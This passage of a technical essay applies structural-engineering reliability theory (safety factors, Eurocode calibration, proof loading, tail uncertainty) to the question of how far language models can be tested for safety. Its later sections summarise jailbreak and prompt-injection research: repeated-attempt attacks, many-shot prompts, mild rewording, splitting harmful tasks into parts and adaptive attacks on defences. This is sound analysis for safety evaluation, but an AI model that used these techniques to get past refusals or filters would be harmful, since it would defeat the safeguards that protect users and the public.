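γ_M = exp((3.04 − 1.645) × 0.1) ≈ 1.15

For a material strength with 20 percent variation, the safety factor would be about 1.32. For a normally distributed permanent load with 10 percent variation, the factor is 1 + 0.7 × 3.8 × 0.1, or about 1.27. Another 10 percent uncertainty in calculating how that load acts on the structure raises the factor to about 1.38, close to the 1.35 that the Eurocodes use.

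The engineer sees only the final check:

R_k/γ_M ≥ γ_G G_k + γ_Q Q_k

R_k, G_k and Q_k are the characteristic values of the strength, the permanent load and the variable load. The Eurocodes' usual load factors are γ_G = 1.35 and γ_Q = 1.5. Suppose 20 kN of the walkway rod's load comes from the walkway itself and 30 kN from the crowd, both as characteristic values. The right side is 1.35 × 20 + 1.5 × 30 = 72 kN. With a γ_M of 1.15, the rod needs a characteristic strength of 83 kN. A lognormal strength with a mean of 100 kN and 10 percent variation has a characteristic value of 84 kN, so the rod just passes. The overall factor is still 2, but it is now split among three partial factors and two kinds of characteristic value.

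American codes use a close relative, load and resistance factor design, which Galambos and M. K. Ravindra set out for steel in 1978:

φR_n ≥ Σ γ_i Q_i

R_n is the nominal strength of a member, the Q_i are the nominal loads, and each load has its own factor γ_i. The strength factor φ is a multiplier below 1. Multiplying by a φ of 0.87 is about the same as dividing by 1.15.

### Calibration against accepted designs

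Code committees do not seem to have calculated all their factors from a chosen target as above. *Reliability Level of the Second Generation of the Eurocodes* (Köhler, Hingorani and Sørensen, 2023) gives figures that allow a check. For concrete in compression, the material varies by 10 percent. The formula for a member's capacity adds another 14 percent of uncertainty and overestimates the capacity by about 3 percent on average. With these inputs, the partial factor comes out at 1.49, very close to the 1.5 in the Eurocodes. For timber in bending, the same calculation gives 1.42, but the Eurocodes use 1.3.

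EN 1990 gives two bases for setting partial factors: long experience of building and a target reliability. Köhler (2020) points out in *Reliability requirements for structural engineering decision making* that, according to the standard, experience is the leading principle for the existing factors. Committees estimated the reliability of already accepted designs, then chose targets and factors so that the new rules would reproduce that reliability.

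The accepted designs had reached their level of safety by trial. In *On the edge of structural code development*, Teichgräber (2024) describes how the British safety factor for reinforcing steel changed. It was 2.0 early in the twentieth century. In 1939, because the war had made steel scarce, the British Standards Institution cut it to 1.8 for parts in direct tension and 1.6 for parts in bending. After the war, engineers judged the lower values acceptable and settled on a single factor of 1.7. A reliability target based on such designs therefore reflects the results of that wartime reduction.

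Formal calibration then makes reliability more uniform across structures. A committee picks a representative set of structures, designs each one with trial factors, and calculates its reliability index β from the limit state function. It then adjusts the factors to minimise the sum of (β − β_target)² over the set, with more weight on common structures.

Using the existing code's average β as the target helps because many errors cancel. Old design formulas often contain deliberately cautious assumptions of unknown size, which engineers call hidden safety. If these affect all the designs in the comparison equally, they hardly change which factors come out best. But the result then can't be used to judge how safe the structures are in absolute terms. Köhler goes further and regards β as a property of the analysis rather than a property of the structure, like its weight.

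The main alternative to setting the target β by tradition is to choose the β that minimises the cost of building plus the expected cost of failure. In Köhler's version, this optimum depends on how much a small increase in strength reduces the probability of failure, not on the probability itself. Gross human error therefore does not affect the optimum, provided that extra strength would do little to prevent the failures such error causes. EN 1990 also makes no allowance for gross errors in its reliability levels and relies on checking and supervision to control them.

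*Target Reliability*, guidance from the Joint Committee on Structural Safety (JCSS), takes its targets from cost-benefit analysis of simple example structures. For a usual building, such an analysis gives a one-year β of about 4.2. The Eurocode's one-year value is 4.7, which means a failure probability about ten times smaller, and Köhler could not find a document that explains where this value came from. It matches the 50-year value of 3.8 only if failures in different years are independent, but they are not entirely independent because a beam that is weak in one year is still weak in the next.

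Vrouwenvelder also objects that the Eurocode's reliability targets don't account for the cost of safety, even though higher targets should make economic sense where extra safety is cheap.

### How evenly the Eurocodes meet the target

Because one set of safety factors covers structures as different as steel frames and timber roofs, some structures end up safer than others. Teichgräber notes that such codes achieve their target reliability only on average across the structures they cover, and that engineers typically check each member without analysing the structure as a whole.

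To measure the spread in β, Köhler, Hingorani and Sørensen calculated it for 810 design situations, covering nine combinations of material and type of failure and many mixes of permanent load, wind, snow and floor load. They did this under each of the three ways of combining loads that the Eurocodes allow. The weighted average β was 3.74 under the simplest rule, very close to the target, and 3.51 and 3.48 under the other two.

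Reliability varied widely around the average. Under the simplest rule, β ranged from 2.4 to 4.5, with a standard deviation of 0.46. These extremes correspond to 50-year failure probabilities of about 1 in 120 and 1 in 300,000. The other two rules gave slightly more even results, with standard deviations of 0.39 and 0.37.

A large part of the spread comes from using the same factor of 1.5 for every variable load, although snow is much harder to predict than the load on an office floor. When Köhler and colleagues let the factors differ, the best values were 1.19 for permanent loads, 1.60 for floor loads, 1.94 for wind and 2.35 for snow, and the standard deviation of β fell to 0.24. They see the present unevenness mainly as a waste of material, but warn against reading too much into the absolute values, which depend on their assumptions about each load and material. Different countries have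 used the three rules for about 20 years, and nobody has reported that this caused more failures.

### The second generation of Eurocodes

The revised Eurocodes do not adopt these factors. In the presentation *EN 1990 ‘Eurocode’*, Formichi (2025), chair of the committee responsible for the standard, still uses 1.35 for permanent loads and 1.5 for variable ones. He quotes three reasons for caution from *Reliability background of the Eurocodes*, a European Commission report by Vrouwenvelder, Dimova and colleagues: the theory behind the optimised factors is open to question, the record of existing buildings shows no urgent need for change, and the economic consequences could be far-reaching. The report describes the present values as an acceptable compromise that meets the target of 3.8 on average.

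The committee relied on the fact that existing roofs are still standing instead of adopting the model's factor of 2.35 for snow. This choice is defensible, though odd for a method presented as a calculation. The factor would make many light roofs heavier and more expensive, based on a model whose results no one can compare directly with failures.

The revision does change the provisions around the safety factors. It treats 3.8 as a "central" value, lets each country set its own target, and gives more guidance on how to do so. It adds a consequence class at each end of the scale, and designers may use rules from outside the Eurocodes for the lowest class. A new part covers existing structures. The revision also explicitly requires robustness, meaning that an unforeseen event should not cause disproportionate damage.

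Both generations of the Eurocodes are available from 2023 to 2028, and the first is due to be withdrawn in the UK on 30 March 2028, according to BSI's *Eurocodes from European ambition to the next generation of structural standards*. *A consistent approach to the calibration of partial factors* (Formichi, Landi and Croce, 2025) describes the discussion of target reliability levels and load factors as still going on.

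### What has to be known first

Every step from the target to the partial factor uses the limit state function, g. FORM uses the slopes of g at the design point, which is far from ordinary conditions. For Köhler's rod, this point lies 3.7 standard deviations from the average, at a combination of stress, thickness and load that probably nobody has ever tested. Engineers trust g there because it comes from mechanics. The force a rod can carry is its yield stress times its cross-sectional area, whatever its thickness.

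They also check the formula against tests. Laboratories load real members until they fail and compare each result with the prediction. In the figures that Köhler and colleagues use, steel beams carry on average 15 percent more than the formula predicts, with a variation of 5 percent, while for masonry the variation is 18 percent. The reliability calculation includes this difference between test and prediction as another random variable. EN 1990 covers design assisted by testing in a separate annex.

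Vrouwenvelder excludes deliberate attacks on a structure because the attacker generally aims for a load higher than the strength and such actions are extremely hard to model. For accidental loads on steel or concrete, the method uses a formula whose error has been measured. Nobody has yet derived such a formula to predict when a language model stops refusing.

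## Whether loads can be ranked on one scale

A rod that carries 80 kN will also carry any smaller load. Every formula so far has relied on this assumption. It means that the loads a given rod survives form an unbroken range from zero up to some value, which is the rod's strength, R. If a rod could hold 40 kN and 80 kN but broke at 60 kN, it would have no single R to use in a safety factor.

This ordering property is the first of the four assumptions behind a safety factor. It is also why a single test is so informative, because a structure that withstands one heavy load will also withstand all the lighter ones.

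### Proof loading

A proof load is a test load above the service load that a structure must survive before use. If a rod survives a proof load p, its strength must be greater than p, so all lower strengths drop out of the distribution. What is left has to be scaled up so that its total probability is 1 again:

f_R(r | R > p) = f_R(r) / [1 − F_R(p)] for r > p, and 0 otherwise

The probability of failure in service is the interference integral over the remaining strengths:

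P(failure | survived p) = ∫ f_R(r) [1 − F_S(r)] dr / [1 − F_R(p)], over all r > p

The less reliable of the two rods compared earlier has a mean strength of 100 kN (standard deviation 20) and carries a mean load of 50 kN (standard deviation 15).

| Proof load | Rods that break in the test | Chance that a surviving rod fails under one service load |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 2.3% |
| 60 kN | 2.3% | 1.3% |
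| 80 kN | 16% | 0.22% |
| 100 kN | 50% | 0.0065% |

The 80 kN test breaks about one rod in six, and the survivors are ten times safer. Venter and Scotti, in *Accounting for Proof Test Data in a Reliability Based Design Optimization Framework*, propose choosing the part's dimensions and its proof load together. The designer sets a limit on the chance that the test breaks the part, then makes the part as light as the required reliability allows. This suits NASA, which makes few copies of most components and proof tests virtually all of them. The method assumes that the test does not damage the parts that pass.

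Engineers can also update a structure's probability of failure using observations other than a proof load. *Notes in Structural Reliability Theory And Risk Analysis* (Sørensen, 2004) gives the general rule that the updated probability is the probability that the structure fails and the observation occurs, divided by the probability of the observation. The observation may be a proof test, an inspection that finds no crack, or years of service without a failure.

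Engineers do not know exactly how much force a test load produces inside a bridge, so de Vries, Lantsoght and colleagues (2025), in *Structural reliability updating on the basis of proof load testing*, remove the low strengths gradually instead of cutting them off at p, as the formula does. They also note that a test result applies only to the loading position and method used. Heavy trucks parked at midspan mainly test the bridge's bending strength, and the bridge could still be weak in shear near its supports.

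A structure that passed a proof load test once might fail a repeat of it. *Reliability of Structures that Pass Imperfect Proof Load Tests* (2019) reports a feeling among practitioners that "you can always pass a proof load test". It accounts for this by assigning strengths below the proof load a total probability equal to the chance that the structure would not pass again. If that chance is 5 percent for a rod that survived 80 kN, and the low strengths keep their relative proportions, the probability of failure is about 0.9 percent instead of 0.22 percent, so a small doubt about the test removes much of its benefit. This matters for language models, which can refuse a prompt once and comply with it a minute later.

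Testing only some of the parts also requires assuming that strengths within the batch are correlated. According to *Probabilistic Models for Proof Load Testing*, testing a sample is nearly as good as testing every part if the correlation is high. If the strengths are uncorrelated, testing a sample is pointless because it doesn't reduce uncertainty about the untested parts.

### Where structures lack the property

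Removing one of two loads can make steel yield. Suppose a steel sheet yields at 350 MPa when pulled in one direction. If it is pulled in two directions at right angles, the standard von Mises formula combines the stresses σ₁ and σ₂ into one equivalent stress, √(σ₁² − σ₁σ₂ + σ₂²). For stresses of 400 and 200 MPa, this comes to 346 MPa, and the sheet holds. Without the second stress, the equivalent stress rises to 400 MPa and the sheet yields.

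Engineers don't need to rank combinations of the stresses σ₁ and σ₂ if they know the formula for the limit state function, such as g = 350 − √(σ₁² − σ₁σ₂ + σ₂²). They can calculate g for each combination, and g = 0 defines the whole boundary between safe and unsafe combinations.

Weight is another load that can help. Wind blowing over a light roof sucks it upwards, and the roof's own weight holds it down. The Eurocodes therefore use a lower partial factor for weight when it is favourable, 0.9 in checks against lifting or overturning. If a roof weighs 20 kN and the characteristic wind suction is 12 kN, the factored weight is 0.9 × 20 = 18 kN and the factored suction is 1.5 × 12 = 18 kN, so the roof just passes. An engineer who applied the usual 1.35 to the weight would accept a characteristic suction of 18 kN, 50% more than the correct limit.

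In both cases someone knew which way each load pushed, but the designers of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State did not. The bridge opened in July 1940 and broke up on 7 November in a wind of about 42 miles per hour (19 metres per second). Its designers had treated wind as a steady sideways pressure, and by that measure the bridge was far from failure. Such pressure grows with the square of the wind speed, so a deck that can withstand a 100-mile-an-hour wind has a safety factor of 5.7 at 42 miles per hour.

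A twisting oscillation destroyed the Tacoma Narrows Bridge. The deck was long, narrow and flexible, and each twist changed the flow of air around it in a way that reinforced the next, so the deck's own motion set the rhythm of the wind's push. Many textbooks attribute the collapse to resonance, the build-up of motion when something pushes in time with a structure's natural rhythm. Billah and Scanlan (1991), in *Resonance, Tacoma Narrows Bridge Failure, and Undergraduate Physics Textbooks*, object that eddies shed by the deck at that day's wind speed would have pushed it about once a second, while the deck took about five seconds per twist.

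Engineers now test models of long bridges in wind tunnels to make sure such twisting would start only at speeds well above any they expect at the site. Wind speed is again a usable scale for that kind of failure, but not for every kind. Eddies can shake a deck within a narrow band of moderate wind speeds but not in a stronger wind. Engineers can check for this too by running the tunnel through the whole range of speeds, which is practical with one variable or a few.

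### Software without a measure of stress

Parnas, van Schouwen and Kwan (1990), in *Evaluation of safety-critical software*, argued that programs lack the regularity that makes tests of physical products informative. Engineers can test a beam under a few loads and infer how far it will bend under loads in between, because a small change in load causes only a small change in bending. In a program, a slightly different input can follow a different path through the code, so a passed test is weak evidence about untested inputs close to it.

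Jackson (2009) makes the same point in *A Direct Path to Dependable Software* and describes a failure that illustrates it. An officer calibrating a fuel valve on the American warship USS Yorktown entered a zero into a database application, and the ship's entire control and navigation network went down. Zero would be the lightest load if inputs could be ranked on a scale like the rod's.

Jackson's other example is an Airbus A320 that overran the runway in Warsaw in 1993. Its software allowed reverse thrust only when the wheels were turning, as a sign that the aircraft was on the ground. The runway was wet from rain, an ordinary condition for a landing, and the wheels did not turn because the aircraft skimmed over the water. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, make the general point that software fails on particular combinations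 of events, "rather than from excessive levels of some identifiable stress factor". They add that nobody knew how to characterise the stress that an environment puts on a program, so a reliability measured in one environment did not carry over to another.

One answer is to prove that a given program responds to similar inputs in similar ways. *Proving Programs Continuous* introduces research on such proofs. A proof would have failed for the Yorktown's database, but where one succeeds, testing a few points makes sense again.

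The other approach is to skip the ordering and test on random inputs drawn from expected use. Jackson estimates that it takes about 5,000 tests without a failure to be 99 percent confident that the program fails on at most one input in a thousand. Those tests cover only inputs that arrive as the tester assumed. Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, also dispute that the statistics of random hardware failures apply to software at all.

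A language model behaves somewhat differently from the database. Its calculations use smooth functions, and similar prompts often get similar answers, though nothing guarantees this. Each candidate measure of load on a model is therefore worth checking separately for the ordering property.

### Number of attempts

Attempts are the easiest case because the property holds by definition. A model that has not failed in 200 attempts did not fail in the first 100. So the model in the earlier example, which withstands 200 attempts and has an account limit of 100, did have a safety factor of 2.

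The number of attempts before a failure varies by chance. The elicitation probability is the chance that a given prompt produces the unwanted behaviour when the model samples its answer. If it is 1 in 200, the model fails after 200 attempts on average, but the chance of a failure within 100 attempts is 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰, or 39 percent. To reduce that chance to 1 percent, the average would have to be about 10,000 attempts, a safety factor of 100. Attempts resemble the exponential load from the chapter on the interference integral, which also needed very large safety factors.

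Different requests also have different elicitation probabilities, and this changes how failures accumulate. Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, sent models up to 10,000 random variations of each harmful request. At that number, the attack success rate was 89 percent for OpenAI's GPT-4o and 78 percent for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It rose with the number of attempts roughly along a power law, a curve in which each doubling of the attempts changes a quantity by the same proportion. (The quantity here was the negative logarithm of the success rate.)

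*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) explains where such curves come from. If each attempt at a request elicits a failure with probability q, the chance of no failure in k attempts is (1 − q)ᵏ, which falls exponentially with k. The average over many requests falls more slowly if enough of them have a q close to zero. For example, if q is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the average is 1/(k + 1), a power law for large k. The curve therefore depends on the mix of requests as well as on the model, so a test set with fewer hard-to-elicit requests would give a different curve.

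The pattern also appears with prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. In its system card for Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025), Anthropic reported an attack success rate of about 5 percent for one attempt, 34 percent for ten and 63 percent for a hundred. If every attempt had the same independent 5 percent chance, at least one of a hundred would succeed more than 99 percent of the time. Some targets evidently resist far better than others, and an average success rate doesn't show which ones.

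### Number of examples in the context

Language models pick up patterns from their prompts, so a prompt containing many examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests makes a model more likely to comply with the next one. *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus and colleagues, 2024) varied the number of examples, n, up to 256 and found that the negative logarithm of the probability of a harmful answer fell along a power law, C n^(−α).

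This comes closer to a strength scale than anything else in this chapter. In the study, further safety fine-tuning raised C, the starting level, but hardly changed α, which sets how fast the reluctance falls. Raising C multiplies the number of examples an attacker needs by a fixed factor, much as a thicker rod needs a greater load to break it. With an α of 0.5, for example, doubling C means that an attacker needs four times as many examples. Enough examples would still get through, unless they no longer fit into the context. A provider knows the maximum context length exactly, so the load has a firm upper limit, which engineers rarely have for wind or snow.

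Later work suggests that the number of examples is the wrong variable. *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* (Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested contexts of up to 128,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and found that context length mattered most. The examples did not have to be carefully written, or even harmful. A provider who had limited the number of harmful examples would have controlled a quantity that only tended to rise with the load, much as Tacoma's designers did with wind pressure.

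### Severity of the request

If a model that refused to explain how to make a nerve agent also refused every less dangerous request it should refuse, testers could concentrate on the worst requests and use them as proof loads.

Models do not rank requests in this way. Andriushchenko and Flammarion reported in 2024 that GPT-4o complied with 1 percent of a set of harmful requests when they were worded bluntly, and with 88 percent after a slight rewording that made each request look milder without changing its content. The 88 percent figure allowed 20 tries per request, but 20 tries at 1 percent each would give only about 18 percent, so the wording accounts for most of the difference.

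Mistakes also occur in the other direction. *XSTest* (2023), by Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, uses safe prompts that resemble dangerous ones, such as a question about how to "kill" a running computer program. One version of Meta's Llama 2 refused 38 percent of them outright. A model can thus refuse a harmless request and comply with a harmful one, which suggests that its refusals depend partly on wording that merely tends to accompany harm.

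These are old models, and developers have since trained against both errors, but the lesson about testing still applies. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) examined 12 published defences, most of which were originally reported to have attack success rates near zero. Attacks that adapted to the defence succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of them. The original tests had used fixed attacks, and passing those was poor evidence that a defence would withstand variants of them. In proof-loading terms, a defence's strengths against different attacks were too weakly correlated for tests on a sample to predict the rest.

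Severity may not be a property of a single request. Some harmful tasks can be split into parts that are each harmless, and a model given only one part has no grounds to refuse it.

### Length of the task

Longer tasks give a model more opportunities to go wrong. If each step has an independent 1-in-1,000 chance of unwanted behaviour, a 100-step task goes wrong about 10 percent of the time and a 1,000-step task about 63 percent. Length can also weaken the model's disposition to behave well. In *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025), OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards worked more reliably in short exchanges and that parts of the model's safety training could degrade as a conversation grew.

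Tasks can be ranked by length only if they are otherwise alike. A conversation of 50 messages is a heavier load than its own first ten messages because it includes them, just as 200 attempts include the first 100. But a day spent tidying a database without incident does not show that a model would behave well in a five-minute task in which it finds a password, because the password is a temptation that the longer task lacked.

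### The certified radius

Image classifiers, which assign pictures to categories, have something closer to a true margin. An attacker can often make a classifier give a wrong answer by changing a picture too slightly for anyone to notice. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) showed how to calculate a distance within which no change to the picture can have this effect.

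The method wraps an existing classifier in a procedure:

1. Add random noise to every pixel of the picture, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.
2. Ask the classifier for its answer.
3. Repeat this many times and return the most frequent answer.

Let p_A be the probability of the most frequent answer under noise and p_B that of the runner-up. The combined system, or "smoothed" classifier, provably gives the same answer for every picture within a distance

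radius = (σ/2) [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)]

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function Φ, and the distance is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. With only two categories, the formula simplifies to σΦ⁻¹(p_A). If σ is 0.5 and the top answer occurs 99 percent of the time, the radius is 0.5 × 2.33, or about 1.16.

The formula is closely related to the reliability index. If the noise is treated as the load and a wrong answer as failure, then P(failure) = 1 − p_A, Φ⁻¹(p_A) is β, and the radius is βσ. The first-order reliability method converts a distance into a probability by treating the boundary as flat, whereas smoothing derives a distance from a measured probability. Smoothing requires neither g nor the assumption of flatness, because Cohen and colleagues proved that a flat boundary is the worst case.

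Inside the radius, the ordering property is proven to hold, so every smaller change is also safe. But the radius is small. A distance of 1 is enough to change one pixel from black to white, or 1,000 pixels by 8 brightness levels out of 255. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the best smoothed classifier for a radius of 0.5 was right and certified on 49 percent of pictures. At a radius of 3, the figure was 12 percent.

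More noise widens the radius, but only up to a point. According to *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* (2020), the largest radius anyone can certify is around 4σ, because even 100,000 noisy copies with the same answer establish p_A only to within about 7 in 100,000 (at 99.9 percent confidence), which corresponds to 3.8σ. Raising σ also makes the pictures harder to recognise. In the same paper, increasing σ from 0.12 to 3.00 on a set of small pictures raised the average radius of correctly classified pictures from 0.34 to 1.80 but lowered accuracy.

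A bigger limitation is that the distance doesn't reliably reflect how different two images look. Shifting a detailed photograph sideways by one pixel changes nearly every pixel value and can put it far outside the certified radius, even though the picture looks the same. The standard method also protects equally in all directions, whether or not a direction matters to a viewer. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes attempts to certify regions of other shapes. Even with these, someone still has to specify which changes preserve meaning.

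### Certificates for language models

This problem is worse for text, because a distance that counts changed tokens doesn't reliably measure how much the meaning changes. Adding the word "not" is a small change by that count but can reverse an instruction, while a paraphrase can replace every word without changing the request.

Existing certificates still measure attacks in tokens or characters. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) presents a defense against attackers who append text to a harmful request. The procedure erases tokens from the end, one at a time, and runs a safety filter on every shortened version. If the attacker added no more tokens than the procedure erases, one of these versions is the original request, so the filter catches the attack at least as often as it catches the plain request. The proof is simple and sound,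 but each extra version gives the filter another chance to flag a harmless prompt by mistake.

SmoothLLM, a 2023 counterpart to randomised smoothing, is a defence that changes random characters in several copies of a prompt and follows the majority of the answers. Its guarantee assumed that changing a certain number of characters always disables an attack. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (Kumarappan and Mehrotra, 2025) points out that this rarely holds in practice and instead assigns a probability to the attack being disabled.

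Chen, Dong and colleagues (2025) estimate such margins in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*. For one form of smoothing, they could certify safety, on average, against any attack that changed up to about 2 tokens or added up to about 6 at the end, which is fewer than a short English sentence contains. The slight rewordings that defeated GPT-4o's refusals might sometimes fall within such a limit, but a full paraphrase would not.

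### Why the scales do not combine

Attempts, examples and changed tokens can each serve as a scale as long as everything else stays fixed, but a real attacker changes other things too. Hughes and colleagues found that combining repeated attempts with a specially prepared opening text raised the attack success rate by up to 35 percent. The number of attempts a model can withstand therefore depends on what else is in the prompt, just as the pull a steel sheet can withstand in one direction depends on the pull in the other.

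Capacity also depends on the setting. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) reported that hidden instructions failed in all 200 attempts when the model worked in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a computer through a graphical screen, without extra safeguards, hidden instructions succeeded about 18 percent of the time on the first attempt and 79 percent within 200 attempts. Capacity measured in one setting would not have predicted how the model handled the same number of attempts in the other.

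After a single test of the steel sheet's yield stress, the von Mises formula predicts whether the sheet will yield under any combination of pulls. A limit state function for a language model would have to cover every combination of attempts, context length, wording and setting. Attempts and context length are numbers, but wording and setting have no unit, so nobody can calculate how many standard deviations separate two phrasings or the slope of g between them, as the first-order method requires. There is also no theory that predicts how the four interact, whereas mechanics predicts the combined effect of two pulls on a sheet. A tester can still establish that a model withstands 200 attempts with one wording, one context length and one setting, but has to measure again when any of these changes or when the developer changes the weights.

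## Whether the distributions are known in the tails

Repeated attempts on a language model lie on one scale, as long as nothing else changes, but turning a safety factor into a probability of failure also requires the second assumption, that the engineer knows the distributions of load and strength. A laboratory that breaks 100 rods learns their mean strength and standard deviation fairly well, so the assumption is easy to check near the average. But the more reliable of the two walkway rods fails about 4 times in a million, typically when its strength is about four standard deviations below the mean. Only about 1 rod in 30,000 is that weak, so the laboratory has almost certainly never broken one.

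### A few bad specimens

Neal and colleagues tested how much this matters. They took a part with a mean strength of 51 and a standard deviation of 5.1, under a load with a mean of 24 and a standard deviation of 2.4. If both distributions are normal, the reliability is 0.999999, or about 1 failure in a million. They then supposed that 1 percent of the loads and 1 percent of the strengths came from normal distributions with the same means but four times the standard deviation. Statisticians call this contamination, and it could represent manufacturing defects or faulty tests. The reliability fell to 0.998989, or 1,011 failures in a million.

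Nearly all of these failures come from the 1 percent of parts with the wide spread in strength. For these parts, the mean margin between strength and load is only 1.3 standard deviations above zero, so a little over 9 percent of them fail. That amounts to roughly 900 failures per million parts overall.

On a graph, the contaminated curves look almost identical to the originals. In the far tails their heights differ by less than 0.0005. Neal and colleagues also drew 100 values from a normal distribution and compared them with six candidate curves, using a goodness-of-fit test that is sensitive to the tails. All six passed. One of these curves gave a reliability of 0.999999 and another gave 0.9957, so the same 100 values were consistent with both 1 failure and about 4,300 failures in a million.

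Taking more measurements reduces sampling error. With samples of 10 from a truly normal population, that error alone could raise the calculated failure rate from 1 in a million to nearly 1,600 in a million. With samples of 1,000, this variation almost disappears. But if the engineer has assumed the wrong shape for the distribution, the calculated rate will be consistently wrong even with a large sample.

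Designing for the worse case takes a lot of extra material. In another of their examples, 3 percent of loads and strengths had three times the usual standard deviation. To get back to one failure in a million, the part would need a mean strength of 87 instead of 51, which raises the central safety factor from 2.1 to 3.6. If the bad specimens don't exist, most of the extra material is wasted. Neal and colleagues do not raise this objection to the method at modest reliabilities, between about 0.5 and 0.95, where the result depends much less on the tails.

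### A deliberately cautious bound

If nobody knows the true curves, an engineer can at least look for a reliability that the part is unlikely to fall below. Neal and colleagues adapted a method by V. V. Bolotin that starts with any value s₁ between the usual loads and the usual strengths. Let W₁ be the probability that the strength is below s₁, and W₂ the probability that the load is above it. Whenever the load is below s₁ and the strength is above it, the part survives. With independent load and strength, this gives

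reliability ≥ (1 − W₁)(1 − W₂)

If s₁ is the point where the load and strength curves cross, the upper bound on the probability of failure is almost exactly the area of their overlap. That area was far too large as a measure of the probability of failure, but a cautious bound should err on the high side. Neal and colleagues added caution by calculating W₁ and W₂ from extreme value distributions, which have heavier tails than the normal distribution. For the part they considered, the lower bound on reliability was 0.9796, or about 20,400 failures in a million. Every contaminated distribution they tried gave a higher reliability than the corresponding bound, though they acknowledge that the method may be too conservative for some practical uses.

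The bound still depends on the accuracy of the curves used to calculate it. Suppose some parts come from a flawed batch whose mean strength is six standard deviations lower, at 20.4. That is less than the average load, so about 74 percent of the flawed parts fail. If they make up 3 percent of production, the total is about 22,000 failures per million, which exceeds the supposedly cautious bound. The engineer can't find out how many parts are flawed by measuring only good ones.

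### Whether the figures can still rank designs

Alfred Freudenthal helped found the calculation of failure probabilities. In a passage that Neal and colleagues quote, he distinguishes large structures from cheap mass-produced goods, whose makers can count failures. The calculated probabilities for structures, he wrote, "can never be checked by observations or measurement" because they extrapolate too far. He thought they could serve as a scale for comparing alternative designs but had no real significance as absolute values. This view qualifies his claim in *Safety, Reliability and Structural Design* that the probability of failure is the only rational quantitative measure of safety.

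Comparing designs is safer because many errors affect both equally and cancel out, but some do not. The first walkway rod has a mean strength of 100 kN and a standard deviation of 10 kN. A thinner rod of more uniform steel has a mean of 80 kN and a standard deviation of 4 kN. Both carry a load with a mean of 50 kN and a standard deviation of 5 kN. If strength and load are normally distributed, the thinner rod is more reliable, with about 1.4 failures per million against about 4 for the first rod. But if 1 percent of each kind have a badly cut thread that reduces their strength by 30 kN, the ranking reverses, with about 5,000 failures per million for the thinner rod and about 370 for the first.

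Engineers may also make different but equally reasonable assumptions. According to *Structural reliability codes for probabilistic design*, two about equally justifiable probabilistic codes can imply costs of failure that differ by several orders of magnitude. The paper therefore calls for a standard code, which would let engineers compare their results but would not bring those results closer to the true rate of collapse.

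Neal and colleagues recommend recalculating any very high reliability with contaminated distributions and trusting the original figure only if the result hardly changes. They also quote the statistician Leo Breiman, who wanted failure probabilities of one in a million "banned from nonfiction literature".

### Safety factors where no probability exists

Uncertainty in the tails can be an argument for keeping safety factors. Doorn and Hansson (2011), in *Should probabilistic design replace safety factors?*, conclude that engineers need both probabilistic design and safety factors. They consider probabilistic calculation good for setting priorities and for judging how much a safety measure helps, but they consider safety factors indispensable against dangers to which nobody can assign a meaningful probability.

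Human error is the most important such danger, since one of the papers on safety factors discussed earlier attributes the great majority of structural failures to it. Suppose a mistake in the drawings halves the strength of the rod in one walkway in 1,000. In those walkways, the first rod has a mean strength of 50 kN, equal to the mean load, and fails half the time. That adds 500 failures in a million to the 4 that the interference integral predicts. If the rod had been designed with a safety factor of 3 and the same 10 percent variation, the mistake would reduce its mean strength to 75 kN and add only about 3 failures in a million.

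The engineer who chose the factor of 3 did not need to know that the mistake happens once in 1,000 walkways, which supports Doorn and Hansson's argument. But the engineer did need some idea of how large the mistake could be, because a factor of 3 does nothing for a rod that the builders forgot to install, and does little if the mistake cuts the strength to a quarter.

Without distributions, engineers usually rely on experience with similar structures to choose a safety factor of 3 instead of 1.2 or 20. A track record is also statistical evidence, though less explicit than a distribution. Its great advantage is that it reflects every danger the structures met, including human error and unforeseen ways of failing, whereas the interference integral includes only the variation that someone has put into it.

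Littlewood and Strigini give a formula for someone who starts with no opinion about a method's chance of success. After n successes in n independent attempts, the expected probability that the next one succeeds is (n + 1)/(n + 2). For 50 walkways that all stood, this is 51/52, which leaves about a 2 percent chance that the next one falls. A record of that length can support a modest claim of reliability, but not a claim of one failure in a million.

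Engineers also can't learn much from a good record about how much strength is left over. *Risk Analysis in Civil Engineering* points out that engineers rarely know the actual stresses in a structure, and because most structures do not collapse, they generally don't know the real reserves of strength either. The structures would look the same whether a factor of 2 was generous or barely enough.

The record applies only to structures like those in it. An engineer can usually tell whether a new walkway resembles the old ones by comparing span, material and crowd. For software, Littlewood and Strigini found no convincing measure of similarity. They ask whether, and how closely, a program that lands an aircraft automatically resembles one that carries out the pilot's commands in flight.

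### What a clean test can prove

If there is no relevant track record, one can create one by testing. Suppose a system fails each trial with probability p and the trials are independent. The probability of passing all n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5 percent gives the highest failure rate that a clean test leaves plausible:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

If n trials produce no failures, the failure rate is therefore at most about 3/n with 95 percent confidence. Confidence here means that a system with a higher rate would fail at least once in more than 95 percent of such sets of n trials. At 99 percent confidence the bound is 4.6/n, which gives the earlier figure of about 5,000 tests for a rate of 1 in 1,000.

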